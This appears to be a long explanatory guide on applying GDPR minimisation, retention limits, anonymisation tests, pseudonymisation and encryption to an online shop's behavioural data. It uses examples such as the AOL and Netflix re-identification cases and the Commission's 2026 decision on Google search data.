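Suppose 50,000 visitors have agreed to the merger through a banner that mentions mouse movements. The model predicts whether each visitor will buy something in the next 30 days. The shop measures how often the model scores a buyer higher than a non-buyer, so guessing would score 50 percent. It decides in advance to accept a loss of up to half a percentage point on this measure when it removes a field, because setting the limit after seeing the results would make it easy to keep a favourite field.

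The shop can test the value of mouse movements only by recording some, so it runs a pilot. It records them for 30 days, then waits another 30 days to see who buys. It trains on 40,000 of the visitors, tests on the other 10,000, and deletes the recordings as soon as it has made its decision.

| Fields in the table | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 80.8% | None |
| Without mouse movements | 80.7% | 0.1 |
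| Without scroll depth | 80.7% | 0.1 |
| Without time on page | 80.4% | 0.4 |
| Without scroll depth and time on page | 79.3% | 1.5 |
| Without mouse movements, scroll depth and server errors | 80.5% | 0.3 |
| The same, with product categories for exact pages and three bands for time | 80.4% | 0.4 |
| Past orders only | 74.0% | 6.8 |

If the shop had tested only one field at a time, it would have wrongly concluded that it could drop both scroll depth and time on page. Either field can replace the other, but dropping both lowers the model's score by 1.5 points. The shop keeps time on page, in bands of under one minute, one to five minutes and over five minutes.

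Mouse movements are the easiest field to decide on. The shop should drop them and remove the code that records them. Using the full table would earn the shop €4,000 a year more than using past orders alone, so if profit rises in line with accuracy, the tenth of a point that mouse movements add is worth about €60. Even that gain may be due to chance, since mouse movements help in six of ten random splits of the visitors and hurt in four. A script that records the cursor's position ten times a second collects 2,400 positions in a four-minute visit, or 120 million over 50,000 such visits. A cursor's path could also reveal a hand tremor, which would bring the data close to health information.

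Even if mouse movements had added three points, worth about €1,800 a year, the shop would still have to ask whether a less detailed version, such as a single number for each visit, would be enough. It would also have to weigh the money against the intrusion. The table of results belongs in the DPIA in either case, because the EDPB expects evidence about the alternatives a company considered.

Reducing detail counts as minimisation too. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) cites the EDPB's view that the principle covers the types of data and their level of detail as well as their volume. For one customer who agreed to the merger, the row might shrink from this:

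```
{"account": "51907", "ip": "198.51.100.77", "pages": ["/tents/ridge-2", "/tents/ridge-3"], "last_visit": "2026-10-14T20:11:53Z", "seconds_on_tents": 412, "scroll_avg": 73, "mouse_positions": 2400, "errors_30d": 1, "orders_24m": 2}
```

to this:

```
{"row": "a91f", "categories": ["tents"], "time_on_tents": "over 5 min", "orders_24m": 2}
```

The shop separately stores the list that links row a91f to account 51907, so that it can still remove a customer who withdraws consent. Because the shop can make that link, the row remains personal data.

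Next, the shop cuts the number of people in the training data. The reduced table gives 77.1 percent accuracy with 5,000 people, 79.4 with 10,000, 80.3 with 20,000 and 80.4 with all 40,000. The shop chooses 20,000, which brings the total loss of accuracy to exactly half a percentage point, and deletes the other 20,000 rows from the training table. It still needs the same data for scoring, because it can score a visitor only from that visitor's recent behaviour.

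Before finishing, the shop should check whether the loss of accuracy affects some people more than others, as Biega and colleagues' results suggest it might. Suppose accuracy drops by 0.8 points for visitors who have never ordered and barely at all for regular customers. The shop can accept that gap for vouchers, but in a fraud model a similar gap could mean more false alarms for new customers, which might justify keeping an extra field. Article 5 requires data to be adequate as well as limited, so minimisation can occasionally call for more data about a group for which the model performs poorly.

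### Setting retention periods

The CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021) recommends keeping logs for between six months and a year. Up to three years may be justifiable where a company uses logs for internal checks against serious misuse of data. The recommendation covers logs of what authorised users, such as employees, do inside an application, and expressly excludes logs from network equipment. Its figures therefore apply to the shop's web server logs only by analogy.

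The CNIL also warns that reusing security logs for other purposes may be a misuse of purpose. Université Toulouse Capitole (2023) keeps logs for at most a year but does not use them after three months, except on an official request or in anonymised form. This is a university's policy rather than a regulator's advice, but the shop could easily set similar limits.

One training round of the purchase model uses 60 days of data. A margin of one month for checking the data and training the model brings the period to 90 days.

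| Data | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs in the security store | 6 months, open to all engineers for the first 3 | Attacks may come to light late |
| Log fields and tracking events for the purchase model | 90 days | 60 days for one training round, plus a margin |
| Mouse movements from the pilot | Until the shop decides | No further use |
| Past orders in the model | 24 months | People buy tents rarely |
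| Past orders in the accounts | As long as national tax law requires | Legal obligation |

A record that serves two purposes can have two retention periods. The shop may have to keep an invoice for years, but that doesn't allow it to use the invoice for the model that long. A log line can also stay in the security store after its copy has been deleted from the joined table.

The marketing team may object that camping is seasonal and that a model trained on autumn visits will do badly in May. The shop could keep weekly totals for each product category, which show seasonal patterns without anyone's individual history, and retrain the model every three months. If it still wanted a full year of individual records, it would have to show by the same kind of test that the totals were not enough.

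Each retention period needs a scheduled job that deletes the data everywhere they are stored, which for tracking events means the vendor's servers, the nightly files and the warehouse. If the shop deletes only the original events, copies will remain in the joined table.

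## Anonymising behavioural data and testing the result

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so if the shop could anonymise its old records, it could keep them for years instead of deleting them after 90 days. But anonymising is itself a use of personal data. The EDPB expects a company to have a lawful basis for it, to tell people about it and to document how it tested the result. It also warns companies not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while anybody in them is still identifiable. Behavioural data are rarely anonymous, because a long enough record of what somebody did usually fits only one person.

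### Why removing names is not enough

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 657,000 users had made over three months, for researchers to study. AOL had replaced each user name with a number, but used the same number for all of a person's searches. User 4417749 had looked up numb fingers, single men, a landscaper in Lilburn, Georgia, a housing development nearby and several people called Arnold. Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who recognised the searches as hers. AOL withdrew the file within days, but other people had already copied it.

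None of those searches alone would have identified her. The reporters could combine them because they all carried the same number, and the shop's visitor number links visits in the same way.

Later that year Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers, without their names, and offered a prize to anyone who could use them to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record in the file. Their program compared the ratings the attacker knew with every record and gave more weight to obscure films. It accepted the best match only if it was clearly better than the second best.

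Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99 percent of the Netflix records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. With dates accurate to three days, two ratings were enough for 68 percent. The researchers then compared the records with the public ratings of a few dozen people on the website IMDb and found what were almost certainly the Netflix records of two of them. The sample was small and neither person confirmed the match, but the result showed that a few public ratings could expose a much longer private history.

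Browsing histories are closer to the shop's data. Sarah Bird, Ilana Segall and Martin Lopatka of Mozilla examined two weeks of browsing by about 52,000 users of its Firefox browser in *Replication: Why We Still Can't Browse in Peace* (2020). They treated the set of websites each person had visited as a profile, and found 48,919 distinct profiles, 99 percent of which were unique. They could also match a profile from one period to the same person's profile from another for about half of the people who had visited at least 50 websites, and for more than 80 percent of those who had visited at least 150.

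The shop's logs cover only one website, so they reveal less than a full browsing history. Its vendor runs scripts on many clients' sites, so the vendor's position is much more like Mozilla's.

Language models have since made this kind of work cheaper. In research from 2025 and 2026, models read what people had written under pseudonyms, picked out clues such as a job, a home town or a hobby, searched for candidates and compared them with the text. Human investigators could already do this for individuals, but models can do it for thousands of people. These attacks need text, which scroll depths and page categories don't contain, so the words that visitors type into the shop's search box are more exposed. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the cost of re-identification further, especially where the clues are spread across public sources, and advises companies to reassess their anonymised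 data periodically.

### The EDPB's three criteria

The Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 would replace an opinion from 2014 and offer a way to test whether a company's data is anonymous. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October. Companies that assessed their data under the old opinion before the new guidelines came out would not have to repeat the assessment.

Suppose the shop wants to give the market research firm a table with one row per visitor and no codes. Each row contains the visitor's region, device type and language, the hour of the visit and the product category.

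Data meets the No Record Isolation criterion if no combination of values in it belongs to only one person. The shop's table fails if only one visitor from region 14 used a tablet set to Finnish to look at stoves at three in the morning.

No Linkage concerns whether someone could match a record to information about the same person held elsewhere. Data are likely to pass if nobody has recorded the same facts elsewhere, as with answers to an opinion poll that doesn't collect age or address. The shop's rows are easier to match because the vendor has its own record of the same visits, and the visitor's employer may have one too.

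No Inference is the hardest of the three to apply. It rules out conclusions that are both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful conclusion could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data in question and does not follow from general knowledge. For example, if a survey finds that green is a popular colour, somebody might conclude that Connor likes green. That conclusion is about Connor but comes from knowledge of people in general, so the survey result is still anonymous.

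Totals can fail this test as well. In another of the Board's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 a year in total, while an internal report shows that five of them, who work in one team, earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

To test whether a conclusion about a person depends on their data, the Board suggests producing the anonymised result twice, once from the full dataset and once without that person's records. If the conclusion is the same both times, it comes from other people's data. Suppose the shop publishes that tablet users in region 7 buy more often than phone users. A reader may conclude that Anna, who lives there and owns a tablet, is a likely buyer, but the figures would support this even if she had never visited the shop. If she is the only tablet user in region 7, however, the table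 contains her own purchase, and her line would disappear without her records.

Data that pass all three criteria are safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, since a row can be unique without anyone being able to tell whose it is. The company must then check whether the isolated or linked records allow somebody to distinguish a person and treat them differently. One success in a large dataset is enough to fail this check, even if the attacker is often wrong. But an attacker has not identified anybody if they guess every salary in an organisation, get one right and cannot tell which one.

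A company can run the tests in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between the people who might hold the data and assumes that somebody will use any available method of identification. This is cautious and may lead the company to treat anonymous data as personal. Under the contextual approach, it examines what each likely holder could do. This is closer to the law, particularly since the CJEU's judgment in the SRB case, but the company may overlook something a holder has access to. The Board suggests starting with the simplified approach and moving to the contextual one if the data fail.

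The shop can assess its table quickly under the simplified approach, because it could match most rows with its own logs. Under the contextual approach, it would have to consider the research firm, the firm's own customers, a dishonest employee and a thief.

### k-anonymity and the shop's table

K-anonymity is a common way to prevent unique rows. A table is k-anonymous if each person in it shares their combination of identifying values with at least k − 1 others. A company can achieve this by making values less precise, dropping columns or deleting the rows that remain too rare.

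The shop's five columns allow 20 regions × 3 device types × 5 languages × 24 hours × 50 product categories, or 360,000 combinations. If its 200,000 monthly visitors were spread evenly at random, about 115,000 of them would be the only person with their combination. Real visitors cluster in the evening and around popular products, so fewer would be unique, but these would include many of the people with an unusual language or schedule.

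| Columns kept | Combinations | Average visitors in each |
|---|---|---|
| Region, device, language, hour, category | 360,000 | 0.6 |
| Region, device, language, category | 15,000 | 13 |
| Region, device, language, hour | 7,200 | 28 |
| Region, device, language | 300 | 667 |
| Region, device | 60 | 3,333 |

Dropping the hour and the category leaves 300 groups of about 667 people on average, but some groups are much smaller. If 2 percent of visitors live in the smallest region, 4 percent use a tablet and 1 percent use the least common language, only one or two people are likely to match on all three. The shop could replace the region with the whole country for that language and device, giving a group of about 80. It could keep that group if it had set k at 50, but would have to delete it if it had set k at 100.

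The shop can then reduce the table to the number of visitors and buyers in each group. These counts are useful for planning stock and may show that laptop users buy twice as often as phone users. They can't replace the joined table, because they give everybody in a group the same purchase rate and the voucher scheme depends on telling those people apart. The shop may still apply a group's rate to a new visitor. The EDPB gives a similar example of a bank that uses anonymous loan records to judge a new applicant. The bank's estimate is personal data about the applicant, but this does not make the old records personal.

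k-anonymity has two well-known weaknesses. It does not consider what the members of a group have in common. If all 60 people in a group bought nothing, anyone who knows that Anna is in it knows that she bought nothing. It also protects one table at a time, so a second table with different regional boundaries may allow somebody to subtract one from the other, as with the engineers' salaries.

### Differential privacy

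Differential privacy deals with both weaknesses by adding random noise. Like the EDPB's comparison, it considers what would change if one person's records were missing, but it turns this into a mathematical limit. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records, M the method that produces the published result, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

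Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every such pair of datasets and every S. Pr stands for probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the company chooses. Since D and D′ can change places, the limit works in both directions. Whatever the company publishes must be almost as likely without a person's data as with them, and a smaller ε makes the two probabilities more alike.

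If an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anna is in the data, a result published with an ε of 0.1 can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent. With an ε of 1 the limit is 73 percent, and with an ε of 5 it is 99 percent, which is hardly any protection. A claim to use differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε.

To publish its 300 visitor counts this way, the shop would add a random number to each. With ε at 0.1, the standard method adds or subtracts 10 on average. A count of 667 might come out as 659, which is still useful. A count of 1 might come out as 13 or −6, so nobody can tell whether the group had any members. ε adds up over repeated releases, so twelve monthly tables would give a total of 1.2 for somebody who visits every month.

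Differential privacy works poorly for rare data. If only one person ever typed a particular search, that search could not appear in a result computed without that person, so no differentially private method could publish it as typed. This hardly matters for the shop, but it makes the method nearly useless for a search engine trying to learn from unusual searches.

### What the Commission ordered Google to share

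The EU's most detailed decision on anonymising behavioural data concerns search logs, the kind of data that AOL published. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with competing search engines on fair terms. Google must first anonymise the personal data in it, without substantially reducing the data's usefulness.

In March 2024, Google began offering a dataset that included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. The advertising news site PPC Land, which reviewed most of the decision's text, reports that Google's thresholds removed at least 90 percent of unique queries and 30 to 40 percent of all search volume. *Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility* (Jerome, Francis and Dewes, 2026) puts the losses at more than 99 percent and 42 percent, respectively.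 That estimate comes from a presentation for DuckDuckGo, a competitor that wants the data.

The losses were so high because most people word their searches differently. Over 13 months, between 80 and 90 percent of queries each came from only one user. Smaller search engines can already answer common searches and need Google's data for the rare ones. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample.

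The Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft rules in April and adopted its final decision on 16 July. The decision does not find that Google broke the law and imposes no fine. It tells Google how to prepare the data:

1. Remove account names, IP addresses, device identifiers and exact times, leaving only the day. This breaks each person's history into loose searches.
2. Delete searches that contain rare terms. Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and bank details, then splits the remaining text into words. Google may share the search only if more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area have used each of these terms within 13 months.
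3. Delete long searches. The limit for each language is the length that 95 percent of its unique queries stay below, which for English is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
4. Put each remaining search in a group of at least 1,000 signed-in users with the same language, region and device type on the same day. If the group is too small, replace the region with the country. If it is still too small, delete the search.
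5. Reconnect up to three searches where a user clicked a suggestion or added words to the previous search.

The Commission's rare-term filter removes only 10 to 20 percent of unique queries. *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer blog post about the draft, gives the example of "best climbing gym Vienna 2026". Google would discard this query if too few people had typed exactly those words, but the Commission's filter keeps it because each part is common. The filter would normally remove a search that includes an unusual name or somebody's home address.

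The fourth step requires at least 1,000 users in each group sharing a language, region and device. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 95 percent of users are in groups of at least 29,000. This k-anonymity does not cover the text of a search, which can still be unique. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that a search made up entirely of common words can get through the filter even if only one person has ever typed it.

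Google proposed replacing each rare search with the most similar common one. In one example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow". The software gave the two a similarity score of 0.97, although the second no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. The Commission rejected the method because fewer than 10 percent of unique queries would have kept their original wording over 13 months.

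The Commission also limits whose data Google must anonymise. If Alice searches for Bob, the dataset must not reveal that Alice made the search, but it may contain Bob's name. The shared data therefore still include personal data, and the GDPR applies to whoever receives them.

### Google's two-hour attack

In April 2026 Google said its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches prepared under the EU's draft data-sharing rules to named people, some of them with sensitive details such as a pregnancy. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be reversed in two hours* attributes the claim to Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google scientist, and describes it as plausible given the technical literature.

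The Commission's reply rests on a definition of acceptable risk. Desfontaines, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, explains how he and the Commission arrived at it. After the technical steps, the risk is too high if an attacker can do any of the following:

- choose a particular person and have a significant chance of finding some of their searches with high certainty
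- choose a search at random and have a significant chance of identifying its author with high certainty
- identify a large number of people with high certainty by fairly simple methods

The Commission found that none of Google's examples met any of these conditions. Google had looked for the worst cases in one week of Irish searches, using 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a great deal of computing power. Its wider testing lasted at least two months, and its team worked without the security checks that a recipient would face. In a separate week of data from the whole European Economic Area, Google found about 2,400 searches that contained a name and an exact address. The Commission considered this very few for a dataset of that size and noted that some of the addresses might belong to doctors' offices rather than homes.

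The Commission also had two outside experts attack the data. They focused on whether someone could reassemble one person's searches, which is how the reporters found Thelma Arnold. In one experiment, a language model sorted searches into 30,000 possible sessions, and the experts examined the five most sensitive by hand. Many of the sessions were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anybody. In another, the experts measured how often an attacker could correctly link searches by the same person. Among 1,000 searches, the success rate was as low as 10 percent for related topics and little better than guessing for unrelated ones.

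Those results support the Commission's position on the main danger, a profile built from unrelated searches. But the manual examination covered only five sessions, and Google objected that the tests focused on English and on searches from the same day. Google also found that the experts' report gave a success rate of 20 percent for very similar searches in a group of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50 percent. The Commission called this a clerical mistake that did not affect the findings.

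Neither side was neutral. Google gains if its competitors receive less data, and it confirmed paying several participants in the Commission's consultation. The blog post *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* criticised Google for making its claim through the media without publishing the findings. PPC Land reports that Desfontaines was a paid adviser to the Commission, though he had once led Google's anonymisation consulting team. Brave, another competing search provider, stood to gain from the data, so its testimony is harder to dismiss. According to TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*, Brave said that data prepared under the draft rules were not "provably anonymous".

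Desfontaines acknowledges that the Commission changed the method where Google's attack experiments showed too much risk. The April draft had required groups of 50 users, and the final decision in July raised this to 1,000. It also made the regions much larger and removed the web addresses of advertisements. A claim to have broken the April draft in two hours is therefore not evidence that anyone could break the July version as quickly.

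Desfontaines rejected differential privacy as largely incompatible with making the data useful, as one would expect when the rare searches matter most. Google had until November 2026 to finish the dataset, and competitors could start receiving it in early 2027.

### Why the result also depends on contracts

The Commission relies on contracts and audits as well as its five steps to make the searches anonymous. The steps reduce the risk of identification to a low "residual" level, and the contracts and audits are supposed to make it insignificant. Recipients must agree not to link the data with other records or try to identify anyone, and independent auditors check them before the first delivery and regularly afterwards.

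Contracts matter here because the recipients are search engines, which have their own logs, often about the same people, and could compare them with Google's data. Altering Google's data enough to make this impossible would destroy most of their value. Google argued that contracts are not enough precisely because recipients could make this comparison. It said the data must be anonymous before they leave the company, and doubted that anyone could reliably detect a recipient who broke the rules.

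The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent the Commission the Board's comments on the draft on 5 May. The Board accepted that contracts can complement technical measures in this case, because a binding Commission decision requires them, but it asked the Commission to state clearly that contracts alone are not sufficient. It also declined to give a general endorsement and warned that the measures "might not be easily transferrable" to other cases.

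Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the Board called the click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise. The final decision followed the Board's requests to remove exact times and limit device types to three, but published accounts of the decision do not mention adding noise.

Two months later, the Board published the draft guidelines, which are stricter in places. Their rule that contracts can only supplement technical measures is consistent with the letter, but they conflict with the Commission's definition over rare cases. Under the guidelines, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everybody in it, and one successful identification can be enough to show that the dataset is not anonymous. The Commission's definition allows a few identifiable records to remain after the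 technical steps, and the people behind those records depend almost entirely on the contracts for their anonymity.

The Commission has a partial answer in the guidelines, under which an attacker who can't tell a correct match from a wrong one has not identified anybody. The Commission's experts found that attackers couldn't tell whether most of their guesses were correct. The contextual approach also allows a company to consider who will receive the data and under what controls. But the Board's list of people to consider includes dishonest employees and criminals, who are unlikely to respect contracts.

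Peter Craddock, a data lawyer in Brussels, called the letter "a careful yet awkward attempt to comfort the Commission", according to Rijo. He disputes both the view that only the searcher's data need anonymising and the weight given to contracts. *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* describes the final rules as a real improvement but doubts whether they meet the GDPR's standard, and finds no other standard that could apply. *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from the privacy think tank CIPL, criticises the EU for working on the question in three separate processes that are "not always in step". The courts may have to decide, since Google can still challenge the decision.

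The shop can use some of the Commission's technical steps. For example, it could delete rare terms and unusually long entries before analysing what visitors type into its search box. It should not rely on the contractual steps, because no binding decision requires its research firm to accept audits, and the Board has warned against applying the Google solution elsewhere.

A minimum of 1,000 people per group would also be hard for this shop to meet, because its 300 groups average only 667 members and most would fall short. If the shop dropped the language column, it would have 60 groups of about 3,333, and it could merge the smaller regions until each group reached the minimum. With a little noise added to each count, the research firm could still learn roughly how many phone users in a region bought something that month, but it would not get the row per visitor that it originally wanted to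 buy.

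## Protecting personal data across several servers

The joined table is now small, but the records behind it are still on the shop's web servers, in its log store and with its vendor. Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to secure personal data at a level "appropriate to the risk". They must weigh the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and severe any harm to people would be. The article lists four measures to consider:

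- pseudonymisation and encryption
- systems that stay confidential, correct, available and resilient
- the ability to restore data promptly after an incident
- regular tests of whether the security works

None of these measures is compulsory in every case, but a company that leaves one out needs a reason. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the CJEU held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate. But the controller must prove that its security was adequate, so the shop should record which measures it chose and why. In its DPIA, the shop rated theft of the joined table as unlikely but very severe, which justifies protecting that table more strictly than, for example, the monitoring program's log lines.

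### Where the data sit and move

A small program on each web server, called a log shipper, sends new lines to a message queue, which holds them until the log store is ready to accept them. With the queue, a training machine and the backups added, the shop's system looks like this:

```
browser       --> [A] web servers --> [B] message queue --> [C] log store --> [D] warehouse
browser       --> [E] vendor ----------------------------------------------> [D] warehouse
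checkout      --> [F] order database --------------------------------------> [D] warehouse
[D] warehouse --> [G] training machine
[C], [D], [F] --> [H] backups
```

Each letter marks a place where personal data sit, and each arrow a connection that somebody could intercept.

| Place | What it holds | Copies that are easy to forget |
|---|---|---|
| A. Web servers | Log lines with IP addresses and visitor numbers | Old log files that stay on the disk after shipping |
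| B. Message queue | Lines on their way to the log store | Delivered lines; the widely used queue Kafka keeps messages for seven days by default |
| C. Log store | Six months of log lines | Search results that engineers have exported |
| D. Warehouse | Events, orders and the joined table | The vendor's nightly files, still in the folder where they arrived |
| E. Vendor | Events with visitor and account numbers | The vendor's own backups and subcontractors |
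| F. Order database | Names, addresses and purchases | Spreadsheets for the accountant |
| G. Training machine | A copy of the joined table | Temporary files, and rows that an analyst printed while checking the data |
| H. Backups | Everything in C, D and F | Customers whom the shop has since deleted |

### Replacing the join key with a code

The analysts who build the purchase model need to know which records belong to the same visitor, but not who the visitor is. The shop can therefore replace visitor and account numbers with codes before the records reach the warehouse. This is pseudonymisation under Article 4(5) of the GDPR if the shop protects the information needed to reverse the codes and stores it separately.

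The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), adopted as a draft in January 2025, give the most detailed advice. The Greek insurers' association ΕΑΕΕ (2025) told its members in December 2025 that the Board had not given a completion date, though publication was expected in 2026. No final version appears to have followed. The draft also predates the CJEU's judgment in the SRB case, which affects who else counts as holding personal data more than it affects the technical advice. According to a summary by the EDPB (2025), replacing the identifiers needs no separate lawful basis, because the basis for the underlying processing covers it.

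The "pseudonymisation domain" is the Board's term for the environment in which nobody should be able to link the codes to people. The controller decides who is in it. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, points out that the risk of re-identification is likely to be higher if the controller ignores outside attackers when deciding this. The shop's domain should therefore include both the analysts who work in the warehouse and any thief who gets into it.

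### Why a plain hash fails

A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length that is practically impossible to reverse. The same input always gives the same output, so two tables can still be matched on hashed visitor numbers. Many companies add no further protection, but an attacker can hash every possible visitor number and look for the same output.

IPv4 addresses, which are still common, have 32 bits, so there are 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses. A laptop that computes 10 million hashes a second with SHA-256, a standard hash function, can hash them all in about seven minutes. A gaming graphics card that computes 10 billion a second needs less than half a second. The list of addresses and hashes takes up about 155 gigabytes, and an attacker can reuse it against any other company that hashed its addresses in the same way.

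The shop's visitor number is no harder to find. The number, 7f3a91c2, has eight hexadecimal characters, so there are again 16^8 = 2^32 possible values. There are only 100,000 possible five-digit account numbers, and the laptop tries them all in a hundredth of a second.

Some companies use a deliberately slow hash function instead. If each attempt takes a tenth of a second, one processor core would need 13.6 years to try every address, but an attacker who rents 1,000 cores would finish in five days. A single core could try all the account numbers in less than three hours. A longer visitor number, of 128 random bits, prevents guessing, but somebody who has also stolen the raw logs can hash the visitor numbers in them and match the results to the table.

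### Keyed hashes and token tables

The EDPB's draft accepts keyed one-way functions, encryption and lookup tables for pseudonymisation, according to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*. A keyed hash includes a secret key in the calculation, so an attacker without the key can't test a guess. Trying every possible 256-bit random key at 10 billion a second would take more than 10^59 years. Anyone who has the key can hash all IPv4 addresses in half a second at that rate, so the protection depends on how well the key is protected.

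A token table pairs each person with a random code. The code has no mathematical relation to the person, so an attacker needs access to the table to link the two.

| | Plain hash | Keyed hash | Token table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | The list of possible inputs | The key | The table |
| What the shop must protect | Nothing, which is the problem | One short key | A table that grows with every visitor |
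| Can several servers produce the same code? | Yes | Yes, if each has the key | Only if they all consult the same table |
| Cutting the link for one person | Not possible | Not possible without a separate list | Delete one row |
| Cutting the link for everybody | Not possible | Delete the key | Delete the table |

A token table suits account numbers better, because the shop must be able to remove a customer who withdraws consent. The shop already keeps one to link row a91f to account 51907. A keyed hash is simpler for visitor numbers, because there are far more of them and they matter only for 90 days.

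The shop shouldn't copy the key to all three web servers. A separate coding service can sit in front of the warehouse and process both the log lines and the vendor's nightly file. For a customer who has agreed to the merger, it would turn this:

```
{"visitor_id": "c05d22e9", "ip": "198.51.100.77", "time": "2026-10-14T20:11:53Z", "page": "/tents/ridge-3"}
```

into this:

```
{"visitor": "k3:5be07d1c94a2f6e8", "day": "2026-10-14", "category": "tents"}
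```

The prefix "k3" shows that the shop used its third key. The service also drops the IP address and the exact time, because an analyst with access to the order database could match them to a named order placed a few minutes later.

Pseudonymisation can also make linking easier, as Stalla-Bourdillon notes, because one code connects everything a person did. The fraud table and the purchase table should therefore use different keys, so that someone who steals both, or who works with one and obtains the other, can't match them by code.

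The shop could also use a separate code for the vendor, which currently receives account number 48213 with each event. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation*, a Dutch legal consultancy's explanation of the draft, recommends giving outside parties different codes from those used internally, so that a breach at the outside party does less harm. With a separate code, a thief at the vendor would get the customer's clicks but no number that also appears in the shop's other systems. The coding service can translate the code when the nightly file comes back.

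### Guarding the keys

The law firm Taylor Wessing's *EDPB at a glance* (2025) summarises the draft's rule that keys and allocation tables are "pseudonymisation secrets", which a company must store apart from the coded data. *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, from the law firm Stibbe, lists the safeguards the Board has in mind, including a separate network segment, a hardware security module (a device that uses keys without releasing them), authentication for every program that calls the coding service, limits on the rate of requests, logs of each use, and trained staff with specific authorisation.

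The coding service needs a rate limit because an attacker without the key could still send it one IP address after another and record the codes that come back. At 100 requests a second, trying all IPv4 addresses would take 497 days, and the nightly job could still code 300,000 records in 50 minutes. But the same limit would let an attacker test all 100,000 account numbers in 17 minutes, so for accounts the shop has to rely on restricting the service to the nightly job and raising an alarm when anything else calls it.

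Replacing keys regularly limits how useful a stolen key is. A new pseudonymisation key, however, gives every visitor a new code, which would split their history in two. To avoid this, the service can write codes under both the old and new keys for the 60 days that a training round covers, then delete the old key and the column of old codes together.

Encryption keys are easier to replace. Companies usually encrypt each file with its own data key and then encrypt the data keys with a master key. When the master key changes, the company re-encrypts only the data keys, which take up a few kilobytes, and leaves terabytes of backups untouched. If a thief has obtained a data key, though, the company must re-encrypt the file, and it can do nothing about copies the thief has taken.

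### What encryption protects against

| Encryption | How it works | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | The two ends of a connection agree on a key and scramble everything between them | Somebody listening on the network | Anyone with access to either end |
| At rest | The server stores data on its disks or in backups in scrambled form | Somebody who steals a disk or copies a backup without its key | Anyone who logs in to the running system, which decrypts the data for them |
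| In use | The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and isolates them from other programs | The cloud provider's administrators, or a thief who controls the operating system | Anyone whom the protected program answers |

The connection between a browser and a shop is nearly always encrypted today. The connections between the shop's own servers deserve more attention, because companies often treat their internal network as safe and let log shippers send data unencrypted. In the shop's diagram, the connection from the web servers to the queue carries every visitor's IP address and page views.

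Encryption in use is the newest of the three and the most expensive to run. It is worth considering if the shop trains its model on a rented machine and doesn't trust the provider, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from the chips it relies on. An authority is unlikely to expect it for voucher predictions.

None of the three stops a thief who logs in with an analyst's password. If the thief requests the whole joined table from the warehouse, the server decrypts the rows from its disk, processes them in protected memory and sends them over an encrypted connection, with every layer working as designed. Stolen credentials, phishing and other attacks on people's identities made up 37 percent of successful breaches in 2024, according to figures from the security firm Mandiant, reported on the blog of its owner, Google Cloud.

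Encryption can still help if the thief's login doesn't include the key. The shop could encrypt the email column with a key that only the mailing program may use. A thief with an analyst's password could then open the table but not read that column. The coded join key has the same effect, because the thief gets rows about "k3:5be07d1c94a2f6e8" and would need to break into a second system to find out who that is.

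Passkeys can also make logins harder to steal. A passkey is a secret key, stored on the user's device, that works only with the website for which the user created it. A fake login page has a different address, so the device produces nothing that an attacker can use on the real one. iTnews' *New account hijacking defences for Google Workspace and Chrome* explains that users therefore can't hand over a passkey in a phishing attack. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, cites Google's claim that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it made security keys compulsory in early 2017. The claim is several years old and comes from a company that sells such keys. Passkeys also don't protect a session after login, so malware on an analyst's laptop could still copy the cookie that keeps the analyst logged in.

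### Giving each person only what the job needs

Least privilege means that each person and program can reach only the data their task requires. In the shop:

- Engineers can search the log store for the past three months, but can't open the joined table.
- Analysts can read the joined table, but not the order database or the coding service's keys.
- The marketing team receives a list of customers who should get a voucher, without scores or browsing history.
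- The log shipper can add lines to the queue but can't read any, so a break-in on one web server doesn't expose the lines from the other two.
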